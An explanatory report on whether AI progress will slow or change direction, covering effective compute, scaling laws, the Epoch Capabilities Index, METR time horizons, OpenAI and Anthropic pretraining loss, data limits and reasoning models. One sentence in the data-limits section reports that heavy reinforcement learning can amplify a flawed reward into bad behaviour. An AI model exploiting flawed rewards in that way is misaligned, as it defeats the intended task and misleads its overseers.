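# Will AI progress slow down or change direction, and what could cause either?

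## What slowing down and changing direction mean

General-purpose AI models are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then write text and computer code, answer scientific questions or operate a computer for a user. The few companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have released stronger models for several years, and in late 2026 most measurements showed improvement speeding up. In the same months, AI shares fell and opposition grew to data centres, the buildings full of chips that run the models. Some observers expect progress to slow, and some expect its pace to hold or rise. Others expect companies to stop pursuing ever stronger models and make better use of the ones they have. People in this debate often misunderstand each other because "slowdown" can refer to at least three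 different events.

A slowdown can be in capability, meaning what a model can do as measured by tests or real tasks, or in spending. The spending is chiefly capital expenditure, which is money for long-lived assets such as chips, data centres and power equipment. A change of direction means that effort moves to other aims, such as running existing models more widely instead of training stronger ones, or that customers move to other suppliers, often cheaper ones.

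Slowing down is also different from stopping. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four paths for AI capability up to 2030, developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a precedent in another technology. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did when it levelled off at about 500 knots after climbing from 1930 to 1960. It could slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the ones that were easy to find with existing methods. It could continue, as it did for computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades. Or it could accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020 when new methods were introduced. The OECD's analysts considered all four plausible.

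### How developers make and use a model

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data to a neural network, a web of simple processing units with adjustable connections. The network learns to predict the data as an algorithm slightly adjusts the connections after each wrong prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. Researchers measure the model by its pretraining loss, the average error of its predictions on data kept out of training, so a lower loss is better.

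In reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes whatever led to the success more likely next time. The reward may be based on what human raters prefer or on a check that a computer can run, such as whether a program works or a sum is right. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants at this stage, but that pretraining loss does not depend on it. A developer can therefore produce a more capable model without improving pretraining loss.

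Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or do work. Each answer uses compute, the amount of calculation, which engineers count in operations or chips. Reasoning systems use much more compute because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and the extra calculation often improves the result. Tillman (2026) argued in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some recent models keep improving even when users give them more compute per task than they ever had in training. What a model can do therefore depends partly on how much compute its user is willing to give it.

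AI companies divide their chips among training, inference and experiments (research compute). A company that shifts chips from training to inference has changed direction, even if it buys as many chips as before.

### Effective compute

A developer can improve a model by training it with more compute or by using the same compute better. Researchers combine the two in a simple identity:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

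Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. The idea of effective compute goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which framed it as a thought experiment about how much more training compute 2012 models would have needed to reach 2018 capabilities. By that definition, the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of about 7.5 million in those six years.

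Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. If training compute grows 3× a year and efficiency grows 4× a year, effective compute grows 12× a year. If training compute then stops growing while efficiency continues at the same rate, effective compute still grows 4× a year. A gain that used to take twelve months would take about twenty-one and a half, which is a marked slowdown but far from a halt. Over three years, effective compute would grow 64× instead of 1,728×.

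The round numbers in the example are close to the estimates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a set of statistics from the research group Epoch AI. Estimates of efficiency growth are less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months, which is a gain of about 2.8× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for 10× a year or more. The term "algorithmic" is a little misleading because it also covers better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data accounted for a 12-fold gain and better model design for a 3.7-fold gain.

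The identity's main weakness is that it treats compute and efficiency as independent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute helps researchers discover better methods, so a pause in compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. The two factors are also hard to measure separately, because many improvements help mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes only about a tenth of the total efficiency gain, at 2023 levels of compute, to improvements that help equally at every scale.

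*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented figures to show how this can inflate an estimate. A company trains one model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the company records an efficiency gain of about 3×. If it ran the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ operations, the old methods could match that smaller model with 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the gain would be 2.5×. By the same reasoning, a developer whose compute stopped growing would probably keep somewhat less than the 4× gain in the example, unless something else sped up its research.

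*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats effective compute as a useful simplification, and its documentation lists what this leaves out. One omission relevant to a change of direction is that better methods may cut the cost of reproducing existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier. Cheap models would then improve quickly even if the best ones improved slowly.

### How the three events come apart

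Capability, spending and direction can change separately or in any combination. In a general collapse of the industry, all three would change together.

| Capability gains slow? | Spending growth slows? | Effort moves? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Developers buy more chips each year for larger training runs, and each run adds less than the one before. |
| No | Yes | No | Developers buy fewer extra chips, but better methods more than make up for it. |
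| No | No | Yes | Businesses take routine work to cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while investors keep funding the frontier. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Lenders pull back, and developers with unchanged aims run fewer experiments. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Developers agree to hold back stronger models and spend the money on serving more customers. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Customers leave for cheaper suppliers and frontier budgets tighten, but researchers find better methods fast enough to keep the pace. |

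AI capabilities have already improved faster during something close to a slowdown in inputs. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. This does not prove that developers can do without hardware growth, since they could still use the chips from the 2023 surge.

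Developers were changing their methods at the time. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) described a year in which the leading companies released smaller models that performed surprisingly well, but no larger models that were dramatically better. The pattern continued with OpenAI's GPT-5, which beat the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although Bengio and colleagues noted that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute.

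Total spending also differs from the size of a single training run. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The largest runs anywhere had probably passed that level by 2025. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was growing about 4× a year and had reached nearly $10 billion a quarter. Much of a developer's compute goes to experiments and serving customers, which the training figure for any one model doesn't include.

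A fall in the AI industry's total spending would not necessarily slow frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If chip sales flattened, these companies could still increase their compute for a time by taking a larger share, as long as they could pay for it.

### Why a few months of data settle little

The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by 14 points a year. That rate could hold, climb steadily to 21 after a year, or fall steadily to 7. After three months, the index would have gained 3.5 points in the steady case, 3.7 in the rising case and 3.3 in the falling case. No one could tell these apart, because the uncertainty range that Epoch AI gives for a single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. The rising and falling cases would take a full year to differ by that much. If the rates keep changing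 at the same pace, the gains after two years would be 42 and 14 points, an obvious difference.

Real data are less smooth than this because developers release models at irregular intervals, so one strong release can look like acceleration and a quiet quarter like a stall. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. It first estimated that this length doubled every seven months, and mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024 based on six data points. *METR Time Horizons* reports that later models confirmed the speed-up, and the newer estimate was a doubling about every three and a half months.

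Even if data confirm that AI progress has sped up, they may not show whether it will keep getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not yet been fitted to. Three of the measures showed acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for other models, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The straight lines imply that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while the steepening curves imply that it will keep getting faster. The two are hard to tell apart on past data, but their predictions would be far apart by 2028.

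The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a similar point about individual companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*: OpenAI and Anthropic each seem to have doubled their pace, roughly, once and at different times, so someone who tracks only the leading company could mistake the two speedups for one continuing acceleration. The same ambiguity affects the newest figures, including METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026) and the much steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss examined in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

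### The main positions

Four expectations recur in the debate, and a person can hold more than one of them, since they concern different things.

Those who expect continued acceleration think that AI systems will do more and more AI research, shortening the time between advances. Those who expect physical or financial limits to slow progress think that chips, electricity, training data or investors' money will run short. Those who expect a turn towards applications, including MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, think that existing models are already good enough for almost all ordinary business uses, and that developers will gain more from running them than from training new ones. Those who favour deliberate restraint, or pacing, want developers or governments to hold back more capable models until people can understand and monitor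 them well enough. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination to achieve this.

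## How fast AI is improving now

Each of these positions starts from a view of how fast AI is improving today, but researchers don't agree on how to measure it. Most use combined scores on many tests, the length of tasks models can complete, or pretraining loss. By late 2026, improvement on all three measures had sped up, but at different dates and by very different amounts.

| Measure | Start of faster progress | New rate divided by old rate |
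|---|---|---|
| Best score of any developer's model on the Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | about 1.9 |
| Length of task that the best models complete half the time | 2024 | 1.4 to 2, depending on the comparison |
| Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | about 7 |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because test scores, task lengths and prediction errors are different quantities. A sevenfold change in one can accompany a much smaller change in another.

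### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Most are informative only briefly, because early models fail almost everything and later ones pass almost everything. Epoch AI gets around this by combining dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outline of the method, traces the AI version to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues.

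The method assumes that a score depends on how capable the model is and how difficult the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A program searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to be run on every benchmark. An old model run only on an easy benchmark can be compared with a new model run only on a hard one through models that were run on both.

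On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 would score 27%, one at 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 73%. Between 160 and 170, the score would rise only from 88% to 95%. When a benchmark is this close to saturated, a large gain in capability makes little difference to the score, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference.

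The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score at the end of 2025, at 154.

Epoch AI's estimate that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.9 comes from lines fitted to roughly four years of record scores. It deserves more trust than a comparison between a few models, which can exaggerate the change depending on the models chosen. For example, the index rose 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 24 points in the next 17 months, to Gemini 3 Pro. That looks like a fivefold acceleration, but it is less reliable, partly because the uncertainty range for GPT-4 alone is 18 points wide.

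The index is also more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the distance between them. The formula assumes a particular curve, and a different curve could keep the models in the same order while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. Any claim of acceleration depends on those distances, which is a good reason to look for the same acceleration in a measure with natural units.

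### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon has such units, since it measures tasks in hours and minutes. To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

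A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how fast success falls off. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, a model would complete one in three tasks that take a person 24 hours. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about three hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for a day and a half of work. Nor does it say how long the model itself takes, which is often much less.

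*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, gives 12 to 16 hours as a plausible range for a leading model's time horizon and advises policymakers to watch how fast the horizon grows rather than its exact level. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows about 3.3-fold each year. At the newer doubling time of three and a half months, it grows more than 10-fold. *METR Time Horizons* counts this as twice as fast, because a year contains twice as many doublings. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the same measure sped up by only 40%, starting in October 2024. The two comparisons use different dates to separate old models from new ones.

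Outside statisticians have since tested how much of this depends on METR's assumptions. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times, which METR treats as exactly known even though some tasks had few successful attempts and others had none. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested.

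METR's curve also assumes that each tenfold increase in human time is an equal step in difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range mainly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years may have required less improvement than METR's curve implies. This does not explain the later growth, from half an hour to many hours.

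The measure's main problem now is that models fail too few of its tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model usually fails as well as tasks it usually passes. As failures become rare, the position of the curve depends on a few very long tasks, and the uncertainty range widens. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update on public models, reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks would help, but METR would have to pay people to spend days or weeks on each one.

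### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The most detailed recent measurement covers only Anthropic. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also includes the company's internal benchmarks.

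According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1, a speedup few people would notice, to 2.9. METR judged overall that the rate had about doubled, and said that neither 1.3 nor 3 would surprise it.

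*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested two explanations. The recorded scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up and make the lower figure more accurate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison.

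Another explanation works even if the scores are correct. Of the two speed-ups that nostalgebraist describes, OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A baseline for the whole industry therefore already includes OpenAI's speed-up, unlike a baseline for Anthropic alone. As an invented example, suppose Anthropic went from 15 points a year to 28.5, a factor of 1.9, while the best models from any developer went from 20 to 28, a factor of 1.4.

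This probably accounts for much of the gap, because both changes of pace are visible in the public index, although the data are sparse. The 1.9 figure describes a change at Anthropic, so the lower figure of 1.4 is more relevant to whether AI as a whole is speeding up.

The shape of Anthropic's acceleration is also uncertain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a one-off jump when Mythos, Anthropic's larger class of model, arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Forecasts depend on how much of the acceleration was a jump, because a steeper slope continues until something changes it, whereas a jump from moving to a larger model does not happen every year.

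Outsiders cannot settle the matter because they lack most of the evidence. Anthropic exercised its right to redact non-public information, removing most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material might not have strengthened the case. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

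METR took no payment from Anthropic, and disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from the company. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is biased, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with published data. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so scores are least certain for the newest models, which determine the recent slope.

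AP (2026) left out some of these limits when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had measured only scores on well-specified tasks, and said it was uncertain how they relate to broader abilities. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and guessed that help from AI itself had caused most of it.

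### Pretraining loss at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Developers rarely share such figures.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or short pieces of words or code. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next, with the sign reversed:

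loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. If that probability were always three quarters, the loss would be 0.29.

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year at the old rate, and it grows by about 17% a year at the new rate. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, which is more than it fell in the almost four years before the change.

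#### Why capabilities are not growing seven times faster

The old rate was low partly because much of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, which does not affect pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch capability index. Loss alone would not have shown this improvement, one of the largest of the period. Scaling up pretraining also improved capability. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly that way, scored 137, well above GPT-4o.

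Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability was rising by 14 points a year, 2 from better pretraining and 12 from reinforcement learning. If the gain from pretraining became seven times as large and the gain from reinforcement learning stayed the same, the total would be 26 points a year, a little under double the old rate. A sevenfold increase in one part can therefore produce a much smaller increase in the total. In reality the two parts do not simply add up, because reinforcement learning tends to work better on a stronger base model.

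The same drop in loss can also improve ability more at some levels of loss than at others. In experiments on smaller models, the relationship between loss and average error on tasks was a curve, not a straight line.

The most direct evidence is that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend in early 2026 but the Epoch capability index did not, and neither did MCI, which METR uses in its own capability updates. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR researchers proposed on 5 December to explain the gap. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, with no room to work through a problem first, whereas benchmark scores also depend on how well it uses a long chain of intermediate steps. The hypothesis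 appeared in a note that had less review than METR's full reports.

#### A new trend or a recovery

The steep line may reflect a lasting change in the pace of research, or it may show OpenAI catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem with a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, almost exactly at the bend in METR's plot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once pretraining worked, OpenAI could apply its accumulated methods and use its existing chips for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, would have been long enough for that.

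gw does not claim to have proved this, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat. A rough calculation shows how much it would change the picture. If the fall since February is spread over the two preceding years as well, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year from early 2024 to November 2026. That is between two and three times the old rate instead of seven.

The two readings predict different things for 2027. If OpenAI is recovering, the loss should level off once it has used up its backlog of methods and spare chips. If research itself has become faster, the loss should keep falling steeply, or at least more steeply than before 2026. The timing of Spud makes a recovery more plausible than a sudden sevenfold speedup in research, but it doesn't rule out a smaller, lasting speedup as well.

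The data are too limited to decide between them. Fitting two connected lines means estimating four numbers (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) from at most 13 points, only some of which fall after February. The points are also not fully independent, because models that a company builds within a few months of each other share methods and data.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI took the test material from its own codebase. Private code is less likely than public text to have entered the training data by accident, but this test set contains only code, written in one company's style. If OpenAI's newer models were trained on more code like this, they would predict the test set better without improving as much on science, law or ordinary prose. Measuring losses on several kinds of text would show whether that has happened.

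On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki's proposal to use loss in setting limits on development. Anthropic's loss also falls over time, but the levels of the two companies' curves are hard to compare unless both measured loss on the same text and divided it into tokens in the same way. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. Predicting this is a more modest use of loss than measuring the pace of AI as a whole, and the example of GPT-4o and o3 fits the more modest use well.

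### Uneven progress across tasks

Nearly all of these measures use tasks with a clear goal and an answer that a person or program can check. Developers favour the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so benchmarks may show the fastest progress where companies have trained their models most.

Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's comparison of trends. The exception was WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on working under such tight limits. This is one benchmark and one possible explanation, but the result is evidence against the idea that every ability has sped up together.

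Benchmark scores can also overstate how well AI agents do real work. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix problems in real software projects, and automatic tests check the results. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Code can pass the tests and still be hard to read or not suit the rest of the project.

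This does not by itself show that progress is slower than the scores suggest. If half of the passing changes were unusable every year, the scores would be too high, but their growth rate would be right. The growth rate would be wrong only if the usable share had changed. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same human review on older and newer models.

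## Diminishing returns, data limits and changes of training method

Each training method yields smaller gains as developers scale it up, which is the main technical reason to expect AI progress to slow. So far, developers have compensated by improving their methods and shifting effort between stages of training.

### What ten times more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), working at DeepMind, published the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

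L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable connection strengths, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set how large these terms are, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

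Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a developer with more compute should enlarge the model and the training text in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the compute allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. The table starts from their model, Chinchilla, and applies the formula to two tenfold increases in compute.

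| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |

The loss falls by 0.072 in the first step and by 0.051 in the second. The second step needs ten times as much extra compute, so each extra unit of compute reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much as in the first.

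These returns shrink smoothly. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining loss above E. A developer can keep making progress as long as its compute keeps multiplying, but the formula predicts no further improvement once compute stops growing.

The constants are less certain than their decimal places suggest. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got values that shrink the first reduction from 0.072 to 0.053. The constants also apply to only one training method and one dataset. A better method has different constants and reaches the same loss with less compute, which is called a rise in algorithmic efficiency.

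### The stock of human text

If DeepMind had spent the first tenfold increase in compute entirely on a larger model and kept the same 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would have fallen by 0.045 instead of 0.072, according to the formula. Even an infinitely large model trained on that much text could not have gone below 1.853. Developers therefore need more data to get the full benefit of more compute, and the supply of human-written text is limited.

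*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of the supply, which is about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This estimate is adjusted for quality and for the possibility of training on the same text several times. If the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

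How close developers are to using up the estimated stock of text depends on the size of the models they train. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the stock. But developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run. The same amount of compute would train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 167 trillion tokens, more than half the stock.

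*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on fresh text, but that further repetition soon lost its value. Developers can also get more from the text they have by selecting and cleaning it, which produced the 12-fold gain that Patel and Han measured.

Another way round the limit is synthetic data, meaning text that a model has generated. A model that learns from its own output also learns its own mistakes. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that models trained repeatedly on such output lose the rarer features of the original text and eventually produce nonsense. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) showed that keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it avoided this collapse. Developers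 get better results still where a program can check the output. If a model writes a hundred solutions and the developer keeps only the ones that pass, the remaining text is more accurate than the model's usual output.

Training environments apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated setting with tasks and an automatic reward, such as a software project with a bug to fix and tests that show whether the fix works. The model produces its own training data by attempting the tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, think that learning from this self-generated experience may overcome a shortage of good text relatively smoothly. However, environments are only as good as their rewards. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and heavy training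 can amplify a flaw in even one reward into bad behaviour.

Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of data will slow AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck. They also cite the opposing argument that most past improvements in methods let models learn more from the same data, in which case a fixed stock of data would limit progress less each year. A shortage seems unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming, where developers can easily generate problems and check answers. It is a more serious threat in fields such as law or management, where checking an answer takes an expert's time or years of waiting.

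### The plateau reports of late 2024

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that pretraining was reaching its limits. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company that year, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet data was not.

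OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April, less than two months after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

Scaling up pretraining made GPT-4.5 a better model than GPT-4o, but few customers would pay its price. Its loss on OpenAI's own test text was lower (0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o), in line with its higher capability score. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, concluded from these figures that pretraining had kept improving, but that it was "boring" and most of the attention had gone to reinforcement learning.

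### The turn to reasoning models

The alternative was already available when the plateau reports came out, because OpenAI had released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. Over many rounds, the models learn to write longer chains of reasoning, check their work and try another approach when one fails. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

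The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a similar method in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the same exam from about 16% to more than 70%. DeepSeek later said its reasoning training cost about $294,000, on top of the roughly $5.6 million it had spent training the base model.

At Anthropic, as at OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3, capability rose without a matching fall in loss. According to figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's article, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of about 0.279, yet scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The larger gain came with 3.7, Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode. Radar Digital cautions in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that the two companies' models were tested for capability under different settings. This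 has less effect on comparisons between models from the same company.

nostalgebraist suggests that reasoning training caused both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, a change of method raised the lasting pace of improvement and did more than add a single jump. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues could report that improvements increasingly came from techniques applied after pretraining, although more compute in pretraining also continued to help.

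### What the gains cost

Reasoning models also have diminishing returns, both in training and in use. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7% with a limited budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute, a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase.

The philosopher Toby Ord made the fullest criticism of this approach in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). He compared two charts OpenAI published for o1. On the mathematics exam, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. By that comparison, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

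Ord traced part of the inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning. The model may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information, whereas in pretraining it learns from every token.

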